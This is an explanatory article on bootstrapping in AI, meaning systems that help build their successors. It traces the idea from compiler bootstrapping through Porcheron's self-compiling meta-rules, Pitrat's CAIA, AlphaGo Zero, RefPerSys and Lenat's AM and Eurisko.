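# Bootstrapping AI: systems that build or improve AI systems, and why the payoff comes late

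## What bootstrapping means, from compilers to AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), bootstrapping means building an advanced system in stages, with each version helping to build the next. People build the first version, called the seed, themselves. They use the seed to do part of the work on the second version, the second to do more of the work on the third, and so on until AI systems do most of the work of building AI systems. The French researcher Jacques Pitrat argued for this approach for decades and tried to carry it out with CAIA, a program meant to do the work of an AI researcher.

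The word "bootstrapping" comes from an old joke about lifting yourself off the ground by pulling on your own bootstraps. Programmers borrowed it for a technique they use routinely, though it sounds just as impossible.

### A compiler written in its own language

A processor executes only machine code, which consists of very elementary instructions. Hardly anyone wants to write large programs that way, so programmers use more convenient languages, and a program called a compiler translates what they write into machine code. But a compiler is also a program, and somebody has to write it in some language. Suppose the designers of a new language, L, want to write its compiler in L itself, because L is much more convenient than machine code. They seem to be stuck, since they can't run a compiler written in L without already having a compiler for L.

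Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l'IA*, sets out the usual escape. (Marc Porcheron, an engineer at the French electricity company EDF, wrote his doctoral thesis under Pitrat.) It goes like this:

1. Choose a small part of the language, L0. It might include loops that repeat an operation a set number of times and leave out loops that run until some condition changes. Write a compiler for L0 directly in machine code. Call it C0.
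2. Choose a larger part of the language, L1, and write a compiler for L1 using only what L0 offers. Call it C1. The processor cannot run C1 yet, because C1 is a text in L0.
3. Give C1 to C0, which translates it into machine code. The result, C2, is a working compiler for L1.
4. Return to step 2 with a still larger part of the language, this time writing in L1. Repeat until the compiler covers the whole of L.

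C1 and C2 are the same compiler, first as the text a person wrote and then as the machine code the processor runs. Only C0 has to be written by hand in machine code, and it is small because L0 is small. Each later compiler is easier to write than it would have been without the one before it.

Pitrat took this as his model. In a 1995 article that Porcheron quotes, he defined bootstrapping as making an object with the help of that same object. He conceded that this looks paradoxical, since nobody can use a thing that does not exist yet, but explained that the definition leaves out time. The process involves a succession of objects, each more refined than the last and each helping to make the next. Pitrat thought the method useful whenever people think that a job would be easier if they had already done it. Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*,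 applies the same idea to software, where version n of a program is used to generate version n+1, which is used to generate version n+2.

The analogy has limits. People write every compiler in the series, and the compilers only translate, which is laborious but requires no ideas. The designers also decide at the start what L will contain, and the process stops once the compiler covers all of it. In an AI bootstrap, the AI systems would have to do some of the design work, and nobody can specify the final system in advance.

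### From compilers to AI

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI programmers wrote much of a system's knowledge as if-then rules, such as "if x is a logician, then x is strange". An inference engine is a program that applies such rules to known facts to derive new ones. Given that Russell is a logician, it derives that Russell is strange. A large set of rules is itself a kind of program, and how well the engine runs it depends on the order in which it tries the rules and how much it stores as it runs.

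Pitrat saw that programmers could bootstrap a language of rules just as they bootstrap any other language. They begin with a starter engine that accepts only a restricted kind of rule and runs the rules in the order the programmer lists them. The final engine accepts the full language and works out an efficient order itself.

Porcheron tried this in his 1990 thesis. He wrote 500 meta-rules, which are rules about other rules. A hundred of them generated the starter language, and the other 400 analysed and compiled sets of rules in the full language. Given any set of rules, they worked out which rules could trigger which others, put groups of rules in order and chose how to run them. Porcheron first applied the meta-rules to the rules of a prototype expert system (a program that encodes a specialist's knowledge) at the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité. The compiled rules reached all their conclusions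 much faster than an ordinary inference engine did. When he showed Pitrat the results, Pitrat told him he now had to apply the meta-rules to themselves.

He did so with about forty of them, those that compile the "if" part of a rule. After compiling themselves, these forty ran much faster than they did on an ordinary engine. They also ran slightly faster than an earlier version that Porcheron had written for the starter engine and ordered by hand, even though the new rules contained less guidance to begin with. This is a real but modest example of a system improving itself. Porcheron's article gives no timings, and it describes one round of self-application, not a series in which each round made the next more productive.

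RefPerSys is a more recent project, intended as a successor to CAIA. Starynkevitch, Chakravarti and Neema (2024), in *Development and Architecture of REFPERSYS*, compare its development to a staircase. The floor is a handwritten C++ program. Each new feature helps generate the next version, to which the developers add another feature, and generated code gradually replaces the handwritten code. The paper presents this as a plan and an initial architecture, without measurements of how much work the generated code saves.

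AI research has largely moved from rules to systems that learn from data. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a code editor, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. Agents can write programs, and AI systems are programs, so an agent can do part of the work of building its own successor. To check whether the successor is better, researchers often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method.

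Statisticians also use "bootstrap" to mean estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data, and in reinforcement learning (training by reward) it means updating one estimate using another. Neither meaning involves building successors.

### Learning, changing one's method, and designing something else

People say that an AI system "improves itself" when it learns by a fixed method, when it changes its own method, or when it designs a different system. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, shows why these differences matter for bootstrapping.

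AlphaGo Zero plays Go, a board game with about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at each turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned from 30 million positions from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. Its single neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated lines of play. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.

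The program plays both sides of a game to the end and records the result as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those produced by the search, and its prediction of the winner is closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which then produces better games for training the network again.

*Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours. As it improved, it began to play the standard corner openings that human players study, from beginners' sequences to advanced ones, as well as strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. It later beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100 games to none, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025).

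AlphaGo Zero improves its own skill at Go, since each version of the player supplies the games that train the next. In that respect, Porcheron is right to count it as an application of Pitrat's ideas. But engineers chose the form of the network, the search procedure and the rule for adjusting the weights, and training doesn't change any of these or make the program better at designing Go programs.

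Human researchers made the later changes to the method, using what they had learned from earlier programs. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one difference in its self-play is that AlphaZero uses each newly updated network at once, without first checking it. Liu and Wang (2026) went further in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* and removed search from training. Their program, QZero, reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months on seven graphics processors.

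Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Porcheron's system changed part of its own method, because its meta-rules altered how it ran its rules, including the meta-rules themselves. Pitrat thought machines had a large advantage over people in changing their own methods. Sabah reports his view that people cannot add or modify processing modules in their brains, whereas a program can rewrite its own modules and become more efficient.

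Designing a different system is distinct from changing oneself, because the designer can stay unchanged. *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (Pitrat, 2008) reports that one component of CAIA wrote programs for solving particular problems. An agent that writes the training code for a new language model is another example. The line between changing oneself and designing another system is blurry, because a program that writes a modified copy of itself and then hands over to the copy does both.

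Bootstrapping requires improving the same skill that produces the improvements. If a system designs an excellent Go player, the process stops there, because the Go player can't design anything. The process continues only if the new system is better at building AI systems, or at least makes its human builders more productive.

### Three claims

Pitrat's case for bootstrapping rests on three claims: people are too limited to build advanced AI unaided, progress will be slow at first and then accelerate, and few institutions will fund the slow part. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

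The claim about human limits has the most supporting arguments. Besides the brain's fixed structure, Sabah lists a short-term memory of about seven items and our lack of access to our unconscious processes, which leaves us unable to explain where our intuitions come from. Pitrat concluded that AI may be the hardest problem people have attacked and that we may not be intelligent enough to solve it alone. Dormoy (2020), in *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, adds that human limits are visible in problem solving and even more so in programming.

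These limits are real, but they may not have the consequence Pitrat drew. Version 3.6 of Linux, the core of a widely used operating system, has 15.9 million lines of code, according to *From CAIA to RefPerSys* (Starynkevitch, 2020). Nobody can remember all of that, so programmers divide the work into modules that one person can understand. Pitrat's conclusion follows only if nobody can divide up an intelligent system in this way. Starynkevitch infers that nobody can from Pitrat's view that intelligence has no simple theory, but he gives little argument for it, and it could well be wrong.

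People must also be clever enough to make the seed, or the process never starts. Pitrat accepted this. Porcheron recalls that Pitrat always stressed how extremely hard it would be to find the smallest set of metaknowledge (knowledge about how to find and use knowledge) that would start the process. He was therefore betting that people can build the seed but not the finished system.

In the same 1995 article, Pitrat wrote that progress would be slow at first, but that every advance would speed up later ones. The slow start is easy to believe because early versions help very little, so people do nearly all the work and must also make the system able to help. The acceleration is harder to establish because it requires the help from each version to grow faster than the difficulty of the next step. The compiler offers no evidence of this, since its series of versions ends. The mathematician I.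 J. Good had predicted a similar chain reaction in 1965, but he expected it to begin with machines that already surpass people, whereas Pitrat expected it to begin with weak ones. Starynkevitch adds that a bootstrapped AI system takes a minimum amount of time regardless of effort, and compares this with the rule that adding staff to a late software project makes it later. If he is right, more money would not eliminate the slow start.

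Institutional funding can keep researchers at work before bootstrapping produces results. In *La collaboration d'EDF avec l'équipe Pitrat, des années 1980 à 2000*, Dormoy (2022) describes arranging EDF's support for Pitrat's team and says that support was modest. He complains that there is money for small questions but very little for big ones. Starynkevitch reports a related complaint from Pitrat, that researchers have too little incentive to build AI systems of realistic size instead of toy demonstrations.

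Both witnesses admired Pitrat, and Dormoy mentions that Pitrat spent far more time on research than on looking for funds. One poorly funded team whose leader seldom asked for money is weak evidence about institutions in general. Dormoy also names an exception, Google's funding of DeepMind, though he regards such cases as rare.

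## Pitrat's CAIA, a program meant to do AI research

CAIA is a problem-solving program that Jacques Pitrat developed from 1985 until his death. The name stands for *Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle*, or artificial researcher in artificial intelligence. Pitrat wanted CAIA to take over his work of improving it, one task at a time. After more than twenty years he still judged it very far from that goal, so CAIA illustrates the slow start he expected of any bootstrap.

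Pitrat was born in 1934 and began a doctorate in AI in 1960, when the field was four years old. According to Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's obituary, *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat* (2020), Pitrat's 1966 thesis was about programs that prove theorems of logic using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. He spent his career at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, where he wrote an early general game-playing program and supervised about seventy theses. From the mid-1980s he concentrated on metaknowledge, and he continued this work after retiring in 2000.

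### Why a program would need metaknowledge

In the 1970s and 1980s, people usually built an expert system by interviewing a specialist and writing down the answers as rules. Pitrat argued in 1979 that this would not work for hard problems. He was replying to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose book on the limits of AI had just appeared in French. According to Porcheron, Dreyfus claimed that there were things computers could never do, and Pitrat replied that nobody could show that the human mind was free of the same limits. But Pitrat entirely agreed with Dreyfus that the AI methods of the time would fail.

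Pitrat explained the failure by arguing that experts cannot list what they know. Much of their knowledge is unconscious, and they recall it only when they need it to solve a problem. A chess player who tries to write down everything she knows will leave out much that she uses in every game. Because interviews leave such gaps, Pitrat concluded that programs would have to discover knowledge for themselves, and that they would need knowledge about how to find it.

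Pitrat also saw that large amounts of knowledge are hard to use efficiently. A programmer can build knowledge into a program's instructions, but with enough knowledge the program becomes so large that nobody can debug or change it. He wanted people to supply knowledge as separate statements in no fixed order instead, so that they could add, remove or correct one statement without touching the others. But the program then has to work out which statement to use at each moment. His solution was to give it knowledge about how to use knowledge efficiently, also written as separate statements.

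Metaknowledge about using knowledge efficiently is fairly easy to write down. Porcheron gives examples of two meta-rules, one that rates rules with fewer conditions as easier to evaluate and another that rates rules with fewer conclusions as less interesting to evaluate. An inference engine can apply these meta-rules exactly as it applies rules about medicine or logicians. It only needs facts about the rules, such as how many conditions each one has.

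Metaknowledge for discovering new knowledge is much harder to find, and in his lectures Pitrat took his example of it from the programs of the American researcher Douglas Lenat. But the bootstrap depends on this kind of metaknowledge, because a system that only gets more efficient at using what people gave it will eventually have no inefficiency left to remove.

Pitrat was right about expert systems. They spread during the 1980s, and Porcheron lists the difficulty of extracting an expert's knowledge, and then of using so much of it efficiently, among the limits that stopped their expansion. Pitrat's remedy follows less clearly, because even if programs must find knowledge for themselves, they need not use explicit rules about knowledge to do it. A neural network also acquires knowledge that no expert could list, by adjusting numbers to fit data. Quinqueton (2022), in *Métaconnaissance ou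 Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, concedes that this approach dominates AI, but thinks it has trouble making explicit what a network has learned. He suspects that its dominance is a temporary result of society's wish for immediate results, though Pitrat's 1979 argument does not show that it must be temporary.

### A rule and a meta-rule

Porcheron's article contains a rule and a meta-rule in the language he designed for his thesis. In English, the rule R1 reads:

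- If y is a friend of x, and z is a friend of y, and z is over 20, then add z to the friends of x.

The meta-rule MR1 reads:

- If c is a conclusion of rule r1, and p is a condition of rule r2, and c and p concern the same relation, and c adds a fact, then record that r1 can trigger r2.

Unlike R1, which is about people, MR1 is about rules, so the letters r1 and r2 in it can stand for any two rules, including the same rule twice. Suppose both stand for R1. R1's conclusion adds a fact about the relation "friends", and its opening condition also concerns that relation. All of MR1's conditions therefore hold, and the engine records that R1 can trigger itself.

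An example shows that this is correct. Suppose Bob is a friend of Ann, Carl is a friend of Bob, Dora is a friend of Carl, and all four are over 20. R1 makes Carl a friend of Ann. This new fact satisfies R1's opening condition again, since Ann now has a friend, Carl, who has a friend, Dora. So R1 also makes Dora a friend of Ann. An engine that doesn't keep track of what it has already added could run the same rule forever. MR1 detects this danger from the text of the rule alone, before the engine runs R1.

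### What happened when the compiler compiled itself

Most of the 500 meta-rules in Porcheron's 1990 thesis analysed and compiled other rules. They used conclusions like MR1's to build a graph of which rules can trigger which others, split the graph into connected groups and put the groups in order. They then set how much intermediate information the engine should store, and generated ordinary code for rules that amounted to a fixed procedure.

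In slides from a 2020 memorial seminar, Porcheron called the system MILORE and described testing it on about fifteen rules for diagnosing faults in a computer system. He measured time and memory as the number of machines in the diagnosed system grew, and compared the results with those of an ordinary inference engine.

Porcheron then applied the compiler to about forty of its own meta-rules, and the compiled version ran slightly faster than the one he had written for the starter engine. His version was fast only because he had put the meta-rules, and the conditions within each one, in a suitable order. The final engine received the meta-rules in no order.

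The system took over part of its programmer's work, which mattered more than the small gain in speed. Somebody had to work out the order for the starter engine by hand, but the final engine worked it out from the meta-rules. Porcheron could therefore discard the starter language without losing any speed. After that, anyone changing the compiler could add a meta-rule without thinking about where to put it.

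But there is reason to doubt that a second round of self-compilation would have helped further, because a compiler changes how fast rules run and should not change what they conclude. After the forty meta-rules compiled themselves, they therefore gave the same output as before, only faster. If Porcheron had run them through the compiled version again, he should have got the same compiled program back. Further progress required better meta-rules, which had to come from him. Self-compilation can lead to accelerating progress only if the system also contains the other sort of metaknowledge, which discovers new meta-rules.

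### From MACISTE to CAIA

In the mid-1980s, Pitrat applied the same idea to the inference engine of his own system, MACISTE. Quinqueton heard him present it in Montpellier in 1986. An inference engine is a program made of handwritten instructions, and Pitrat set out to gradually replace them with rules about how to use rules. He suggested measuring progress by a half-life, as with radioactive isotopes, defined as the time it takes to halve the number of instructions in the program. Quinqueton gives no measured half-lives, though a series of them would have shown whether the work was accelerating.

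At the same talk, a software engineer asked Pitrat how he dealt with proving that a program is correct and eventually stops. Pitrat answered that the asylums were full of people with bugs. He seems to have meant that something can be intelligent and still make errors. He judged whether a new version of his system was better than the old one by running it and looking at the results, and never tried to prove it.

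MACISTE's problem solver grew into MALICE, which became the solver inside CAIA. MALICE handles constraint satisfaction problems, which involve finding values for unknowns that satisfy a set of conditions. In a Sudoku, for example, the unknowns are the empty cells, and the conditions forbid repeating a digit in a row, column or block. MALICE draws heavily on ALICE, a program that Pitrat's colleague Jean-Louis Laurière wrote for his thesis in the 1970s.

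Laurière explained his approach most clearly for Rabbit, a successor of ALICE. The solver first uses the constraints to narrow the range of each unknown. For example, if x + y = 10 and x is at least 7, then y is at most 3. It then picks a value for one unknown, narrows the ranges again, and repeats this until its choices no longer rule out enough possibilities. At that point, it writes a small program for this particular problem that tries all the remaining combinations, then compiles and runs it.

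Rabbit gives every constraint a weight to decide which unknowns this program should deal with first. An equation gets the greatest weight because random values rarely satisfy it, and a "not equal" constraint gets the smallest because they nearly always do. Rabbit then divides each weight by the number of unknowns in the constraint. An unknown that occurs often in heavily weighted constraints comes early.

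A user of MALICE can choose among three ways of solving a problem, which Quinqueton describes as follows:

- In the intelligent mode, MALICE reasons its way to a solution with very few guesses, rather as a person would.
- In the combinatorial mode, it immediately writes a program that tries the combinations, then compiles and runs it.
- In the improved combinatorial mode, it reasons until nothing is left but guessing, adds any useful constraints it has derived, and only then writes the program.

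CAIA surrounds this solver with other programs that do some of what a researcher does. Pitrat's 2008 report describes five agents, three of which he considers the most important. (An agent here is a program with its own tasks inside a larger system, not a language model.) MALICE finds elegant solutions. MONITOR watches MALICE while it works. MANAGER chooses what to do next and has by far the most duties. It invents new problems, runs experiments, looks for symmetries in how a problem is stated, and generates the knowledge that MALICE uses. It also tries several methods on hard problems, analyses why MALICE failed to find an elegant solution, searches the results for anomalies, and gathers the information needed to find a bug.

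CAIA can do this because Pitrat stored its knowledge in declarative form, as statements a program can inspect rather than instructions it can only execute. Sabah explains that each solving method comes with triggers that indicate when it may be relevant, conditions that forbid it, and priorities that determine its urgency. CAIA can therefore search among methods as well as values. It also records the functions it is running, so it can stop at any step, examine its own state and resume. It uses these records to produce an explanation, which justifies the solution, and a "meta-explanation", which gives the metaknowledge that led it to try useful steps and avoid useless ones. Pitrat compared these abilities to consciousness, but in *Artificial Beings* (Pitrat, 2009) he warned that by saying a program "thinks", he meant only that it processes data to determine what it will do.

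Sabah gives an example of what searching among methods can save. The task is to find all positive whole numbers m and n below 10<sup>18</sup> such that

4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034.

A naive program would try 10<sup>18</sup> values of n. A slightly better one would use the fact that n² must also be below 10<sup>18</sup>, which leaves about 10<sup>9</sup> values. CAIA doesn't have to try any. The right-hand side and 4m are both even, so 3n² must be even, and therefore n is even. Then n² is a multiple of 4, and so is the left-hand side. But the right-hand side ends in 34, so it is not a multiple of 4, and there is no solution. The same proof works if m and n can be any whole numbers, a case where no program could try every value.

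### The Saint-Exupéry problem

Pitrat discussed a longer example on his blog, and Quinqueton translates it. The problem goes back to the French writer and pilot Antoine de Saint-Exupéry. One-centimetre cubes exactly fill a rectangular box whose height equals the diagonal of its base. The area of the base is 311,850 times an unknown prime number. The task is to find the height of the box.

With A and B for the sides of the base, C for the height and P for the prime, the task is to find positive whole numbers such that

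A × B = 311,850 × P  
A² + B² = C².

CAIA solved it as follows.

1. It looked for symmetries, meaning ways of swapping the unknowns that leave the constraints unchanged. It found only one, which swaps A and B. To avoid finding every solution twice, it added the constraint that B is no larger than A.
2. It split the problem by whether the unknowns are even or odd. The product A × B is even because 311,850 is even, so A and B cannot both be odd. Three cases remain: both are even, only A is even, or only B is even.
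3. If both are even, A × B is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is not a multiple of 4, P must be even, and the only even prime is 2. So A × B = 623,700. Thirty pairs of even numbers have this product, such as 3,850 and 162. CAIA tested each pair, and A² + B² was never a perfect square.
4. If only A is even, then B and C are odd. The square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. So A², which is C² − B², is a multiple of 8, and this is possible only if A is a multiple of 4. Again A × B is a multiple of 4, so P is 2 and A × B is 623,700. CAIA tested the 36 pairs of this kind and found no solution.
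5. If only B is even, the same argument applies with A and B exchanged. There are 24 pairs, and two of them work.

The solutions are A = 825, B = 756, C = 1,119 and A = 1,155, B = 540, C = 1,275. The box is therefore 1,119 or 1,275 centimetres high.

CAIA derived many more constraints than these. It numbered them as it worked and, when it finished, kept only those the solution needed. Apart from the original constraints, the earliest one in the explanation is number 22. The conclusion that P is 2 when both sides are even is number 34.

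The mathematicians' solution uses no trial and error over pairs. It introduces three new whole numbers, M, N and D, such that A = D(N² − M²), B = 2DMN and C = D(M² + N²). Substituting these in the equation for the product again gives P = 2, and then

M × N × (N − M) × (N + M) × D² = 311,850 = 2 × 3⁴ × 5² × 7 × 11.

D² must divide the right-hand side, so D must divide 45. According to Quinqueton's article, D can be 3, 5, 9 or 15, but only 3 and 15 give solutions, the same two that CAIA found. Pitrat thought CAIA's version was longer but clearer, though that is a matter of taste. CAIA's argument uses only simple facts about even and odd numbers, but it also involves testing 90 pairs, which few people would want to do by hand. The human argument is shorter because somebody thought of introducing M, N and D, and CAIA did nothing comparable.

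This is good problem solving, but it is mathematics, not AI research. The search for symmetries is the step most relevant to bootstrapping. CAIA treats it as another constraint problem, in which the unknown is a way of rearranging the letters, and solves it with the same methods it uses for everything else. Any improvement to the solver therefore also improves the symmetry search, which prepares problems for the solver. Pitrat hoped to organize all of CAIA's work this way.

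### How much of the work CAIA did

In *Artificial Beings*, Pitrat described running CAIA on an ordinary personal computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Each run, which he called a "life", lasted more than 3 million seconds, or over a month, and he did not intervene or look at what was happening. During a life, CAIA created methods, tried them on problems, invented new problems and ran experiments to see whether other methods would find better solutions. It could identify faulty instructions and break out of a loop caused by a bug.

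Pitrat kept three jobs for himself. He interpreted CAIA's analyses of its experiments, corrected the bugs it located, and decided when to make a new version and what to change in it. He described this last role as being the leader of the bootstrap. He also made CAIA's work easier by choosing a narrow field. CAIA started with only constraint satisfaction problems, and he was adding arithmetic problems when he wrote the book. He stated every problem in a formal language, which avoided the ambiguities of French or English.

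CAIA went through about 1,500 versions between 1985 and 2009, or one about every six days, and each helped to generate the next. Pitrat evidently counted MACISTE as an early stage of CAIA. He thought that when each version is better than the last, either the steps become larger or the person has less to do. He also reported that CAIA could do a growing number of tasks at least as well as he could, though the book's opening chapter gives no measurements of this.

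One remark in the book suggests why progress was slow. Pitrat wrote that CAIA could have run for longer, but he usually stopped it after about a month because by then he had more than enough improvements to make. CAIA produced results faster than he could use them, so a faster computer would only have added to the backlog. The bottleneck was interpreting the results, one of the jobs he had not managed to hand over to CAIA. Sabah reports that Pitrat joked that AI researchers are too intelligent and not lazy enough, so they do much of the work their systems should do.

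The best-known figures for how far CAIA got come from an account on the website of Yseop, a French software company. It gives the recollections of two admirers and former students of Pitrat, the writer and Yseop's founder, who attended a seminar he gave in Paris. According to the account, CAIA solved 230 families of problems, usually better than algorithms designed for a single problem, and had itself programmed about 15% of its modules. The account does not define a family or a module, or identify the algorithms CAIA outperformed.

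Other descriptions of CAIA give a more impressive number: roughly half a million lines of C, none of them written by Pitrat. Sabah puts the figure at 450,000. Starynkevitch counted 506,160 in a copy with a February 2016 date in its name, and he confirms that CAIA generated them all. But CAIA did so by translating declarative rules that Pitrat wrote, using other rules that he had mostly written too. A compiler similarly turns a programmer's C into machine code, and generating code in this way is different from devising it.

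| What CAIA produced | Share of the program | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| C code translated from declarative rules | All of it | CAIA did the translation, much as a compiler does |
| Modules that CAIA programmed itself | About 15% (Yseop) | CAIA took over work that Pitrat used to do |

The 15% is therefore the figure that matters for bootstrapping, and even that may overstate how much CAIA invented. According to the Yseop account, Pitrat added new rules and meta-rules whenever he turned to a new problem, and CAIA used the meta-rules to rewrite its existing modules. On this description, CAIA was finding better ways to do what Pitrat had already taught it to do.

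The translation was still worthwhile because it allowed Pitrat, who worked alone, to maintain a program that would otherwise have needed a team. Starynkevitch ran the 506,160 lines through SLOCCount, a tool that estimates development effort from a program's length, and got 138 person-years. That is certainly more work than CAIA saved, because the tool assumes that people typed every line, and generated code is often longer than what a person would write. But even a much smaller saving could be large for one man.

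CAIA also depended on a lot of software from outside the bootstrap. Pitrat acknowledged that it used two programs it had not written, the Linux operating system and the compiler GCC, which turned its C into machine code. He told Starynkevitch that CAIA used only a small part of C and so did not depend much on GCC. Starynkevitch checked and found that compiling CAIA used about 80% of GCC's optimisation steps. He guessed that the program would run perhaps 30% slower without them. GCC has 5.6 million lines of code, more than ten times as many as CAIA. Pitrat's bootstrap had hardly begun to replace the software it depended on, but requiring it to replace everything seems unreasonable, since human researchers don't build their own computers either.

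A single percentage can't show whether CAIA's progress accelerated, as Pitrat's theory required. Without acceleration, CAIA would have needed about two centuries to program all of its modules, if it took about thirty years to program 15% of them. According to Sabah, Pitrat expected his hopes for AI to be fulfilled in about a hundred years, and the Yseop account reports that he knew he would not live to see CAIA completed. He recommended that other researchers carry on with quicker successes such as deep learning in the meantime.

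### After Pitrat's death

Pitrat gave one of his last lectures at Sorbonne University in November 2018 and died on 14 October 2019. Colleagues and former students held a seminar in his honour in March 2020, and in 2022 a French AI journal, the *Revue Ouverte d'Intelligence Artificielle*, devoted a special issue to him. MALICE was available on his website, and Starynkevitch published the C code of CAIA, which compiles on a Linux computer in about fifteen minutes.

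CAIA is much easier to run than to develop further. Pitrat gave the reason in *Artificial Beings*, when he apologised for writing so little about other people's systems. He wrote that such a program may have hundreds of thousands of instructions and that an accurate description would fill thousands of pages, so only its author can really describe it. He was thinking of programs such as Lenat's, but the same difficulty applies to his own. CAIA's generated C code makes the difficulty worse, because code that no person has to read need not be divided into parts that a person can understand. Pitrat led CAIA's bootstrap, and the program could not continue it without a leader.

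Starynkevitch chose to start again with RefPerSys (short for "Reflexive Persistent System"), free software that he develops with Abhishek Chakravarti and Nimesh Neema. "Reflexive" means that the program can inspect and change itself. "Persistent" means that it keeps what it has built up between runs, by writing its entire memory to text files before it stops and loading them when it restarts.

The design of RefPerSys differs from CAIA's in several ways. Starynkevitch considered it a mistake that CAIA never requests extra memory while running, and RefPerSys does so routinely. He also intends it to run several tasks at once on a modern processor. Pitrat wanted CAIA to generate as much of itself as possible, but Starynkevitch thinks that replacing all existing software is futile. He plans to give RefPerSys declarative knowledge about how to use existing programs, including Google's machine-learning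 library TensorFlow. This would avoid a lot of work, but the system would rely permanently on parts it cannot improve.

In March 2020 RefPerSys was at an early stage. Its developers were working on the graphical interface and had not yet built the agenda, which was supposed to choose the next small task to run and let tasks add to or reorder the task list. They still planned to compile meta-rules into code, as Porcheron had done thirty years before, and to generate most of the system's C++. Starynkevitch was asking for volunteers, old hardware, funding and a practical problem that somebody would pay to solve.

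## Lenat's AM, Eurisko and Cyc

AM, Eurisko and Cyc are programs by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023). AM (1976) discovered mathematical concepts using heuristics that Lenat had written. He designed Eurisko (1983) to discover new heuristics as well, which Porcheron's self-compiling rules could not do. He began Cyc in 1984, having concluded that a program needs a huge stock of common knowledge before it can learn much by itself, and hired people to enter that knowledge by hand.

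### How AM chose what to work on

Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford. His summary for the oral exam, Lenat (1976), *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search*, presents AM as a model of one part of mathematical research, developing new concepts. AM proposes definitions and conjectures but cannot prove anything.

According to *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979), AM starts with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept is a record with 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, estimated worth and so on. Most slots are empty at the start, and AM does nothing except choose slots and try to fill them.

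It keeps an agenda, which is a list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". Each task comes with reasons for doing it, and AM combines the reasons into a rating. It then works in a loop:

1. Take the task with the highest rating.
2. Collect the heuristics that might help. Lenat attached each heuristic to a concept, and it also applies to every more specialised concept. To find examples of equal sets, AM can therefore use its heuristics about predicates in general, or about any concept at all.
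3. Run these heuristics for a limited time, which is longer if the reasons for the task are good. A heuristic may fill a slot, create a new concept or add a task to the agenda.
4. Go back to step 1.

AM reached numbers while looking for examples of equal sets. It picked pairs of objects at random and tested them, and hardly any pair passed. One of its heuristics was that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker test might be more interesting. AM therefore weakened "equal" in several ways, and one result was "has the same length as". Sets of the same length have the same number of elements, so AM could build the natural numbers from this relation. It then defined addition, multiplication and the inverse of multiplication, which splits a number into factors.

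Lenat tested how much the task ratings mattered by making AM alternate between the highest-rated task and a random one. He reports that this only halved AM's speed, though AM no longer looked like a rational researcher to the person watching. But AM would have slowed by about the same amount if the random tasks had achieved nothing, so the experiment suggests that its progress depended mostly on the ratings.

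### From divisors to primes

One of AM's heuristics is to look at extreme cases. If a function f maps each member of a set A to a member of an ordered set B, then the members of A that map to the smallest or largest members of B are worth studying.

Let f be the function that turns a whole number into the set of its divisors, so that 6 becomes {1, 2, 3, 6}. These sets can be ordered by size. The heuristic therefore recommends studying the numbers with the fewest divisors, and Lenat's printout of one run records what AM did next:

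| Number of divisors | Examples AM found | What AM concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No number has 0 divisors |
| 1 | Only the number 1 | 1 is the only such number |
| 2 | 24, including 13 | No obvious pattern, but worth a new concept |
| 3 | 11, including 49 | All are perfect squares, so worth a new concept |

The numbers with two divisors are the primes, so the user renamed the concept "primes". AM then looked at the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Each root had exactly two divisors, and AM conjectured that, conversely, the square of any number with two divisors has three.

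AM could not prove the conjecture, but it is true and the proof is short. The divisors of a number n come in pairs, d and n/d. If n has an odd number of divisors, some d must be its own partner, so n = d². If n has exactly three divisors, they are 1, d and n. Then d has no divisors except 1 and itself, so d is prime. Conversely, the square of a prime p has only the divisors 1, p and p².

Pitrat used this example in his lectures. AM also explored the opposite extreme, numbers with very many divisors, and Lenat lists a result about them among the few novel ideas AM produced. In Porcheron's retelling of Pitrat's example, that extreme yields nothing of obvious interest.

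Lenat excluded heuristics that could help in only one situation, since these would have amounted to telling AM the answer. The same heuristics led AM to split numbers into both products and sums. It conjectured from the products that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and from the sums that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 new concepts, about half of which were well known to mathematicians.

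### Why AM ran out of discoveries

AM then slowed down. It never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation, and never came close to fractions. Lenat's first explanation was that AM could invent concepts but not heuristics. A mathematician who enters a new field gradually learns which questions are fruitful. In number theory, AM was still using heuristics that Lenat had written for sets, and they became less useful as its concepts moved further from the original ones.

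The remedy seemed easy because Lenat assumed that AM's methods for reasoning about concepts would also suffice for reasoning about heuristics. He would rewrite each heuristic as a concept with slots, so that heuristics could work on each other. He began this project, Eurisko, in 1976, and at first the results were terrible.

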